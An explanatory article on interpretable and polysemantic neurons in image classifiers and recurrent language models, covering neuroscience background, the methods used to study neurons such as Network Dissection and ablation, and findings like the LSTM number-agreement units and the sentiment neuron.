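# Interpretable, Polysemantic and Recurring Neurons: The Evidence Before Superposition Was Formalised

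## What is an interpretable neuron, and how is one found?

An interpretable neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network whose activity follows a property that people can name, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a review. From about 2012, researchers reported such neurons in networks that classify images, recurrent networks that process text one step at a time, and networks that generate images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that many researchers treated meaningful neurons as an almost trivial fact, while many others suspected that the known cases were mistakes.

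Before superposition was formalised, researchers examined three claims: that some neurons track one thing, that some respond to several unrelated things (polysemantic neurons), and that the same kinds of neuron appear in networks trained separately (usually called universality or convergent learning). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) then gave a formal account of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

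### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A typical layer computes each output number by multiplying every input number by a weight learned in training, adding up the products, and passing the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Each output number is called an activation, and its position in the list is a neuron. A neuron fires when its activation is high. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" for any single dimension of any component's output, so that one layer block of the language model BERT has 768 neurons.

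Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in this period, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with high values wherever the pattern those weights detect occurs. Because the whole grid comes from the same weights, researchers usually count a channel as one neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a close variant of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Their network's third convolutional layer has 384 channels. Its last three layers are plain lists of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, with no positions. The final layer has one neuron for each class in ImageNet, the 1.3 million labelled photographs on which the network trained.

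A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, feeding its previous activations back in along with the next character or word. A neuron in such a network, often called a "cell", is one number that the network updates at every step. It can carry information from the start of a sentence to the end, which a neuron in an image classifier does not need to do.

Researchers also study combinations of neurons. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer,

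d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations and the weights d₁ to dₙ set how much each neuron counts. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. For a direction that is no neuron, take the list of numbers with which a language model represents "man" and subtract it from the list for "woman": the difference, as Elhage and colleagues note, gives a gender direction. A feature is the property of the input that a neuron or direction responds to. There are infinitely many directions in a layer and only a few hundred or thousand neurons, so anyone who studies neurons one by one is betting that they are special. In some layers the architecture gives a reason to think so, usually because the activation function acts on each neuron separately (a privileged basis).

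### Local and distributed codes

Neuroscientists were the first to ask what a single neuron responds to. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals round spots, and the cells stayed silent. Then in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell fired. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying it "went off like a machine gun". The cells turned out to respond to lines and edges. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cortical cells in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. They classed 233 as simple, meaning that each had neighbouring regions of the visual field, separated by straight boundaries, where light excited or inhibited it. For many of these cells the best stationary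 stimulus was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. They called the other 70 cells complex. One of these needed a horizontal slit but responded to it at any height within a patch of the visual field about three degrees across.

Horace Barlow turned such findings into a principle. His 1972 paper on a neuron doctrine for perception set out five "dogmas". The first, as reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions at the level of cells, not at any coarser or finer level.

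If some cells respond to edges, cells further along might respond to whole objects, or even to one person. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term in its title to a comic story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a surgeon removes some 18,000 cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. The cells respond only to a mother, from any angle and in any medium. Without them, Portnoy remembers the red dress that walked around the house but cannot say who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic units. Barlow thought one cell too few to represent a percept, and suggested a small group of "cardinal" cells.

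Gross's own laboratory had found neurons in monkeys that responded selectively to faces and hands, but even the most selective face cells usually responded, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. Gross took this as a sign that a particular face corresponds to a pattern of activity across a group of such cells.

People who built artificial networks by hand faced the same choice of code. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local representations, in which one unit stands for each entity, from distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Ten on-off units can represent ten entities under a local code, but they have 1,024 possible patterns of activity.

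Besides citing their capacity, Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes generalise without extra machinery. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it stores the fact by adjusting the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". The pattern for "gorilla" shares many of those units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. In a local code, this happens only if the designer adds a process to spread the change from one unit to its neighbours. However, two patterns over the same units are hard to hold at once, so the simplest distributed networks have trouble representing chimpanzees and onions together. Hinton and colleagues also conceded that local codes are easier to understand and implement.

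However, "distributed" is a relative term. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto use it for any relationship between two levels of description, such as concepts and neurons, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A neuron that fires for snouts can therefore be both a local code for snouts and a small part of a distributed code for dogs. So finding an interpretable neuron does not show how the network represents other concepts.

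The most famous candidate for a grandmother cell is a neuron that responded to the actress Halle Berry. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. Of 993 units, 132 responded significantly to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. The Halle Berry neuron, in the hippocampus, fired for photographs of her, a drawing of her, Berry in costume as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". These have no visual feature in common, and Quian Quiroga told Scientific American that the neuron was responding to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry".

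Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that code uniquely for one percept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects, although six of the eight were "multi-units", signals that may mix several cells. The sessions were also short and covered a tiny fraction of what a person can recognise. Their best argument is that they would have been unlikely to find a cell that responded to only one thing in the world, because the first session with a patient used only about 94 pictures on average. Each cell therefore probably responds to more things than the sessions revealed. The same reasoning applies to any artificial neuron that a researcher has tested on a limited set of inputs.

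### Four ways to study a neuron

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on every input and change the network at will, which they cannot do with a patient's brain. They mainly use four methods to answer different questions about neurons.

The simplest method is to run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly the neuron fires, and inspect the top examples. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Kádár and colleagues that took the 20 five-word contexts with the highest activation for each neuron and had people work out what they shared. This method shows what the neuron responds to on real inputs, and can reveal a second kind of input that nobody expected. But the judgement is subjective, and the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly may differ from those that activate it moderately. Two properties can also occur together so consistently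 in a dataset that the examples cannot show which one the neuron responds to. If every top picture shows a dog, the neuron may be responding to dogs or only to fur.

Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, dispenses with the dataset and constructs an input. Nguyen and colleagues, who credit the technique to Erhan and colleagues (2009), write the goal as finding the image

x* = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ],

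where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. The procedure starts from a random image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. Without the penalty the result is usually unrecognisable, because the space of possible images is so vast that a great many meaningless ones satisfy the objective. One common penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

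The method adds causal evidence. As Olah and colleagues point out, everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so an image full of curves is evidence that curves themselves drive the neuron, rather than something that merely accompanies them in photographs. One weakness is that the penalty also shapes the image. Another is that the image shows only one way of exciting the neuron, and there may be others. Erhan and colleagues found that different random starting points usually led to the same final image, which could wrongly suggest that the neuron responded to only one kind of input.

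Neither method measures how well a neuron matches a property. A researcher can measure this by using the neuron alone as a classifier, choosing a threshold and predicting that the property is present whenever the activation exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of inputs with the property that pass the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of inputs without it that pass. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information about the property and 1 for a neuron that separates the two groups perfectly. This area is the probability that a random input with the property activates the neuron more than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Quian Quiroga and colleagues applied this test to brain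 cells. The curve for the Halle Berry cell had an area of 0.99, larger than the area under any of 99 comparison curves for randomly chosen groups of pictures.

A threshold on one neuron can learn almost nothing by itself, whereas the more usual "probe", a classifier trained on all the neurons of a layer together, may memorise the task and so reveal little about the network. Both methods need labelled data, so they can only test for properties somebody thought of in advance. A high score also shows only a correlation, since a neuron that responds to fur could classify dogs well.

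Ablation tests whether the network uses a neuron. The researcher sets the neuron to zero, or to some other fixed value, and measures what the network then does worse. If accuracy on dogs collapses, the network was relying on that neuron for dogs, whatever its top examples look like. If nothing changes, this doesn't prove that the neuron was unused, since other neurons may carry the same information. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon had to remove every mother cell, and Gross notes that losing one or two grandmother cells might leave the percept intact. Ablating groups of neurons would address this problem, but a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, and Sajjad and colleagues report that researchers have had to use approximate searches.

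### Multifaceted and polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to very different-looking inputs may still represent one thing. Nguyen and colleagues called such neurons multifaceted. Their main example is the output neuron for the ImageNet class "grocery store", which fires for rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Ordinary feature visualisation tends to blend these into one incoherent picture. To separate them, the researchers sorted the class's training photographs into ten clusters, averaged fifteen photographs from the middle of each, and started the optimisation from each average. This gave a recognisable image for every cluster. They also applied the method to hidden neurons, those between input and output, and found several facets at every layer, with more in the higher layers.

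A polysemantic neuron responds to things that have no concept in common. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it detects some subtle likeness between cats and cars, because its feature visualisations contain distinct whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They call a neuron "multifaceted" if it responds to several kinds of thing, and "polysemantic" only if those kinds are unrelated.

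Deciding that facets are unrelated takes judgement. The grocery store neuron's facets can be treated as one concept because they share a class label, although the network classified some of the synthetic images as "custard apple" or "fig" ahead of "grocery store". Hidden neurons have no label, so somebody has to decide whether human faces and lion faces, which both excite one known neuron, count as one concept or two. The answer matters to anyone who wants to explain a network through its connections. A weight between two neurons with one meaning each has a single interpretation, but if each neuron has five meanings, Olah and colleagues calculate that the weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

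## Which neurons in image classifiers tracked recognisable things?

### Face and cat neurons from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a network could learn something like a grandmother cell from unlabelled pictures alone. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on them for three days, using 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input from its own activations, so training used no information about which frames contained faces.

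Afterwards they looked for a neuron that could separate faces from everything else. Their test set had 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were other objects drawn at random from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, spaced evenly between its lowest and highest activation, and kept the best accuracy. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly.

The face neuron's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because answering "no face" every time scores 64.8%. As a tougher baseline, Le and colleagues cut 100,000 random patches from the training pictures and measured how closely each patch matched each test picture. The best patch reached 74%. The face neuron beat it by about eight points but misclassified nearly one picture in five. Luck in picking the best of so many neurons explains little of its score, because the best neuron in the same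 network before training reached only 67%.

The most convincing evidence comes from a control experiment. The test faces came from one photo collection and the other test pictures from another, so a neuron might score well by responding to a difference between the collections unrelated to faces. Le and colleagues removed the training frames in which a standard face detector found a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a template's. The extra accuracy therefore depended on faces in the training data.

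The same search found neurons for cat faces, with an accuracy of about 75%, and for human bodies, with about 77%. The best templates for these reached about 68%.

### Detectors that no label asked for

Most later work studied classifiers, which are trained on labels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) devised a way to show which parts of a picture activated a channel in a network similar to AlexNet. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, until they reached pixels. One operation, max pooling, has no exact inverse because it keeps only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus approximated an inverse by recording the position of each maximum during the forward pass.

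For a random sample of channels, they projected each channel's nine strongest activations. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in the third layer responded to textures such as mesh, and also to text. Fourth-layer channels responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The top pictures for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

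As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture while recording the channel with the strongest response. Its activity dropped sharply when the square covered the part the projection had picked out. However, the classifier did not always depend on that part. In one photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel.

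These individual examples don't show how common such channels are. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) counted them in a network trained only on scene labels. They used the AlexNet design and 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories such as bedroom, art gallery and bookstore.

To label a neuron, Zhou and colleagues first had to find which part of a picture it responded to (its receptive field). For each of the neuron's top pictures, they made about 5,000 copies, each with a different 11-by-11-pixel patch covered, and mapped how much covering each patch changed the activation. They then centred the maps on the point of strongest response and averaged them. In the last convolutional layer, the region that mattered was only about 72 pixels wide on average, although the architecture allows a neuron there to draw on a square 195 pixels wide.

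Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then looked at the 60 pictures that most strongly activated each neuron, with the relevant regions picked out. They wrote down the common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. A neuron's precision was the share of its pictures that fitted the theme, and about 60% of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 channels detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp channel responded to a particular type of lamp.

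Zhou and colleagues examined whether a network develops detectors for objects that no label mentions, such as lamps, because those objects are common or because they help it recognise scenes. The number of detectors for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in scene photographs, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a scene. The researchers also removed objects one by one from bedroom pictures for as long as the network still classified the pictures correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the final versions. Both results suggest that object detectors emerge because they help with the task.

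Classifiers trained on objects also develop detectors for things they were not trained to label. For *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) wrote a program that displays every channel of a network live while the user moves objects in front of a webcam. Their network was trained on ImageNet, which has no class for faces or text, but channel 151 in the fifth layer responded to faces despite changes in size, pose and lighting, and other channels responded to text. Yosinski and colleagues reasoned that faces and text give useful partial information about ImageNet's classes.

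The live display also revealed responses that top-activating examples miss. The nine top pictures for channel 151 all showed human faces, but the channel also fired for cats and lions. Another channel, whose nine top pictures showed dogs, also responded to flowers on a blanket. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the code in later convolutional layers was "somewhat local", but noted that not every channel matched a natural part of an object.

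### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

Asking people about every neuron becomes impractical in networks with thousands of channels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers with a dataset of pictures that people had already labelled. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect labelled pictures. The dataset, called Broden, merges several existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, which may be colours, textures, materials, parts, objects or scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".
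2. Run every picture through the network, and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. This is the channel's threshold.
3. Enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the picture and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry each concept's label.
5. Give the channel the label of the best-matching concept, and call it a detector if the match exceeds 0.04.

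The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). For channel k and concept c,

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|,

where Mₖ(x) is the set of marked pixels in picture x, L꜀(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the pictures. An IoU of 1 means that the two sets are identical, and an IoU of 0 means that they never overlap.

Suppose the dataset contains a million pixels, so a channel's marked area is 5,000 pixels. If dogs cover 10,000 pixels and 3,000 of these are also marked, the union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 3,000 = 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 3,000 / 12,000 = 0.25. This is a high score for this method. The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), singled out bus and airplane detectors with scores above 0.25 as especially good.

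Bau and colleagues tested the automated labels on AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For each neuron with a human-written description that raters had accepted, they asked raters whether the automated label described most of 15 highlighted pictures. A second group of raters judged the human descriptions in the same way. The extended study also sorted the neurons by type of concept.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with an accepted description | Colours and textures | Objects | Human labels accepted | Automated labels accepted |
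|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Automated labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden's colour and texture concepts described only a minority of the neurons well. Even in the fifth layer, raters rejected 29% of the labels.

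### Which networks have the most detectors?

Colour and texture detectors dominate the early layers, and object detectors become more common in later ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in VGG-16, a deeper network, trained on scenes. The 512 channels of the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, the channels matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

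Zhou and colleagues compared architectures by counting the distinct concepts that had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* gives counts for objects alone. AlexNet had 49 object detectors covering 21 kinds of object when trained on ImageNet, and 81 covering 40 kinds when trained on scenes. ResNet had 858 covering 75 kinds when trained on ImageNet, and 774 covering 84 kinds when trained on scenes. Part of this gap arises because ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256. VGG had the most distinct concepts per channel.

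Width also mattered within a single architecture. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, many more concepts gained a detector, although accuracy barely changed. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few concepts. The network may have reached the limit of what it could separate, or there may have been no more concepts that helped it classify scenes.

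The training task affected the number and kind of detectors. Networks trained to classify scenes had more detectors than those trained to classify objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never received coloured input.

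Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, continued its training on scenes, and observed changes in what individual channels detected. A channel that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to respond to horses and cows. Of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their original concept.

A network with more detectors is not always more accurate. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

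### What a cut-off of 0.04 lets through

All these counts depend on a low cut-off. In the example with 10,000 dog pixels, a channel passes if about 580 of its 5,000 marked pixels fall on dogs, so almost nine-tenths of its strongest activity can lie elsewhere. Chance would put only about 50 marked pixels on dogs, and when Bau and colleagues scored random directions in a layer, far fewer of them passed than neurons did. Passing therefore shows that the channel has some preference for dogs, but not that it is a dog detector in the ordinary sense.

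The method also gives each channel one label, even when several concepts pass the cut-off. Bau and colleagues illustrate this with two channels in GoogLeNet. One responds to both horses and dogs, and the other to both jets and white ellipsoids. The method can thus count a polysemantic neuron as a detector of whichever concept it matches best.

Raising the cut-off would not solve the problem, because a good detector can have a low IoU. The marked area is about 0.5% of the dataset, so for a concept that covers 10% of it, as sky might, the IoU can hardly exceed 0.05 even if every marked pixel is correct. In a later study, Bau and colleagues marked the top 1% of positions instead, and one channel in a VGG-16 network still scored only 0.09 for airplanes. Yet a single threshold on that channel separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet pictures with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing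 scores 50%. Neurons that respond to a concept missing from Broden also go uncounted, so the totals omit some good detectors as well as including some weak ones. Comparisons between networks are safer, since Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the counts but not the ranking.

### Automated labelling since Network Dissection

Later methods dropped the fixed list of concepts. MILAN (2022), for instance, trained a captioning model on human descriptions of neurons to write new descriptions. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also tests each new concept on the neuron. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. The scores go back to the language model, which proposes another concept, usually for ten rounds. One neuron was first labelled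 "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more strongly. On average, about a quarter of the concepts LINE found were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They reasoned that a good score should fall if a label becomes much too narrow or much too broad, so they removed half of a concept's labels at random in one test and added extra ones in another. Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests. IoU was one of them, so the weakness of Network Dissection lies more in its cut-off and vocabulary than in its formula.

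Checking a label against only a neuron's top-activating pictures can't show whether the label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for cats and dogs. All its top-activating pictures show animals, so the label "animal" scores as well as "pet". The crowd workers' precision scores from 2014 and the acceptance rates in the table above both have this flaw.

The area under the ROC curve failed too. If 10 pictures out of 1,000 show pets, and a neuron fires equally for those 10 and for nothing else, the area is 1. Removing half of the pet labels only lowers it to 0.9975, because the five unlabelled pets are far outnumbered by the 990 pictures for which the neuron does not fire. The IoU, calculated over whole pictures, falls from 1 to 0.5.

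Zaigrajew and colleagues report an average area of 0.95 for their labels, well above the older methods they tested. They also report a measure that passed both tests, the correlation between a neuron's activation and a separate model's estimate of how well each picture fits the label. Their labels had the highest overall average correlation, but the average was below 0.1 for every method on every network. Errors in the separate model's estimates could explain some of this, but the labels still seem to predict much less of a neuron's activity than an area of 0.95 suggests.

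Newer methods also allow for neurons that respond to several things. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a method that clusters a neuron's top pictures and labels each cluster separately. OpenMAIA is an AI agent that experiments on neurons. Its instructions, reproduced in *AnyBottle* (2026), are to join the concepts with "OR" if a neuron is selective for more than one. Labelling methods can also be applied to units other than neurons. The experiments in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) cover both ResNet channels and the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate a layer's activations into more interpretable components.

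## What did single neurons in recurrent language models track?

A language model learns to predict the next character or word from the text before it. In a recurrent model, the activations have to carry any information about earlier text. Predicting a closing quotation mark, for example, requires some record that a quotation is open. Training provides no labels for this information, but between 2015 and 2019 researchers found several records of this kind in single neurons.

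### Cells for quotations, brackets and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in two texts: *War and Peace*, with about 3.3 million characters, and the source code of the Linux kernel, with about 6.2 million. They concentrated on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), in which every neuron has a memory value c. At each step t, the network updates this value and computes the neuron's output h:

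cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g

hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate value g lies between −1 and 1. The network recomputes all four at every character from the current input and the layer's previous outputs. The cell keeps its old value when f is 1 and i is 0, and replaces it with g when f is 0 and i is 1. A cell could track quotations by storing a value near 1 at the opening mark, holding it, and storing a value near −1 at the closing mark. Karpathy and colleagues noted that anyone could write down weights that do this, but they knew of no evidence that training on real text would produce them.

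To look for such cells, they coloured each character of a passage according to a cell's value. One cell switched on inside quotations. Another started each line with a high value that fell slowly with every character, so its value indicated how long the line had been. A forget gate fixed at 0.98 would produce a similar decline, leaving about a fifth of the starting value after 80 characters. Other cells responded to comments and strings in the code, to the brackets after an "if", and to the depth of indentation.

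The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the training algorithm traced errors back through only the last 100 characters and so could not directly connect the end of a longer quotation with its beginning. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. They also found several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, which a long memory requires.

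Most cells had no obvious meaning. In a blog post from May 2015, Karpathy estimated that about 5% had learned something interesting and interpretable. That would be about 26 cells in the paper's largest LSTM layer, which had 512. He gave no criterion for counting a cell as interpretable, so the figure is hard to compare with the counts for image classifiers. In a network trained on Wikipedia's source text, for example, one neuron was active inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark links, but only from the second bracket onwards, so a different neuron probably recorded the first. Karpathy called these interpretations "slightly hand-wavy", because the network's state was large and mostly distributed.

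The coloured text shows only that a cell's activation correlated with a feature of the passages that somebody read. Karpathy and colleagues did not switch off any cells to test whether the network relied on them. They did show that their networks used distant text in some form. On *War and Peace*, their best network had a cross-entropy (an average penalty for giving the correct character a low probability) of 1.077, compared with 1.195 for a statistical model limited to the previous 20 characters. The LSTM also did better than the statistical model on special characters that depend on distant text. This would be expected if it used its quotation and bracket cells, but other cells could have carried the same information.

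Translation networks also need to track length to stop at about the right point. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, studied systems in which one recurrent network encodes the source sentence and another generates the translation. They found that a group of hidden units, rather than a single unit, learned to track and control the length of the output.

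### Two neurons for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, used ablation to find which neurons a network needed for subject-verb agreement. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. An English verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "the boy near the cars greets the guy". They gave the network everything before the verb and compared the probabilities of "greets" and "greet". They counted an answer as correct if the right form was more probable, so guessing scores 50%. They generated 600 sentences for each condition from templates.

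They then fixed each neuron at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Two neurons, both in the second layer, stood out. In the table, a dash marks a fall in accuracy of less than 10%.

| Example sentence | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
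| The boys greet the guy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet the guy | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |

Lakretz and colleagues found that removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy only for plural subjects, and removing neuron 988 only for singular ones. Removing any other single neuron did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. They called the two neurons "grandmother" cells.

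On a standard test set of sentences from real text, removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing neuron 988 had no comparable effect. That set mixes many kinds of sentence, and the damage from removing neuron 988 appeared only when the researchers isolated the difficult ones.

Lakretz and colleagues also recorded the gates while the network processed sentences. At the subject, the input gate opens and the neuron stores the subject's number. On the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate closes, so a later noun such as "cars" cannot overwrite the number of the subject "boy". However, the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, which Lakretz and colleagues speculated helps with compound nouns, whose number depends on the second noun. When the verb is due, the stored value makes the matching verb forms more probable, because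 the neuron's outgoing weights to singular and plural forms have opposite signs.

Another neuron, 1150, appears to control these gates. To find neurons that track sentence structure, the researchers trained a regression to predict how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's grammar, and picked out the neurons with unusually large weights. The activity of neuron 1150 increased between the subject and its verb and dropped abruptly afterwards, even when another verb came in between. Its connections to the forget gates of neurons 776 and 988 were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean for connections to those gates, and its connections to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. While neuron 1150 is active, these connections preserve the stored number and prevent new nouns from changing it.

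Removing all the structure-tracking neurons together lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun, but removing neuron 1150 alone did not have an effect similar to removing 776 or 988. The evidence that neuron 1150 acts as a controller comes mainly from its activity and its connections.

The network could still handle simple sentences after losing any single neuron because it also stores number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all the neurons except 776 and 988 at the subject, then tested it at each later word. They used only sentences in which the two nouns differed in number. The area under the ROC curve was high at first but fell to zero around the second noun. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, so zero means the classifier was consistently wrong, because the neurons now carried the number of "cars"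 instead of "boy".

Ten neurons in the second layer each behaved like this. Removing all ten reduced performance on simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. The network therefore uses a distributed code over short distances and a local code over long ones, and whether it needs neuron 988 depends on the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues obtained the same key findings when they retrained the network from different random starting weights.

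### The sentiment neuron

Whether a reviewer liked a product is more abstract than quotation marks or verb endings, which are visible in the text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) spent about a month training a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character.

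To see what it had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled reviews and took the value of every neuron after the last character. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from these 4,096 numbers whether each review was positive or negative. The regression minimises

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight on neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This "L1" penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to exactly zero. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the company recounts that the classifier used surprisingly few neurons, and that a closer look revealed one that was highly predictive by itself.

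A threshold on this neuron's value correctly classified 92.30% of the test reviews in a set of IMDB film reviews. A classifier that used all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. A strong older method, trained entirely on labelled reviews, had scored 91.87%, and the best system at the time had scored 94.09%. Radford and colleagues inferred that this neuron contained almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

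As the network processes text, the neuron's value changes sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", but OpenAI noticed that it also changes at the ends of phrases and sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. This suggests that the neuron responds to more than individual emotional words.

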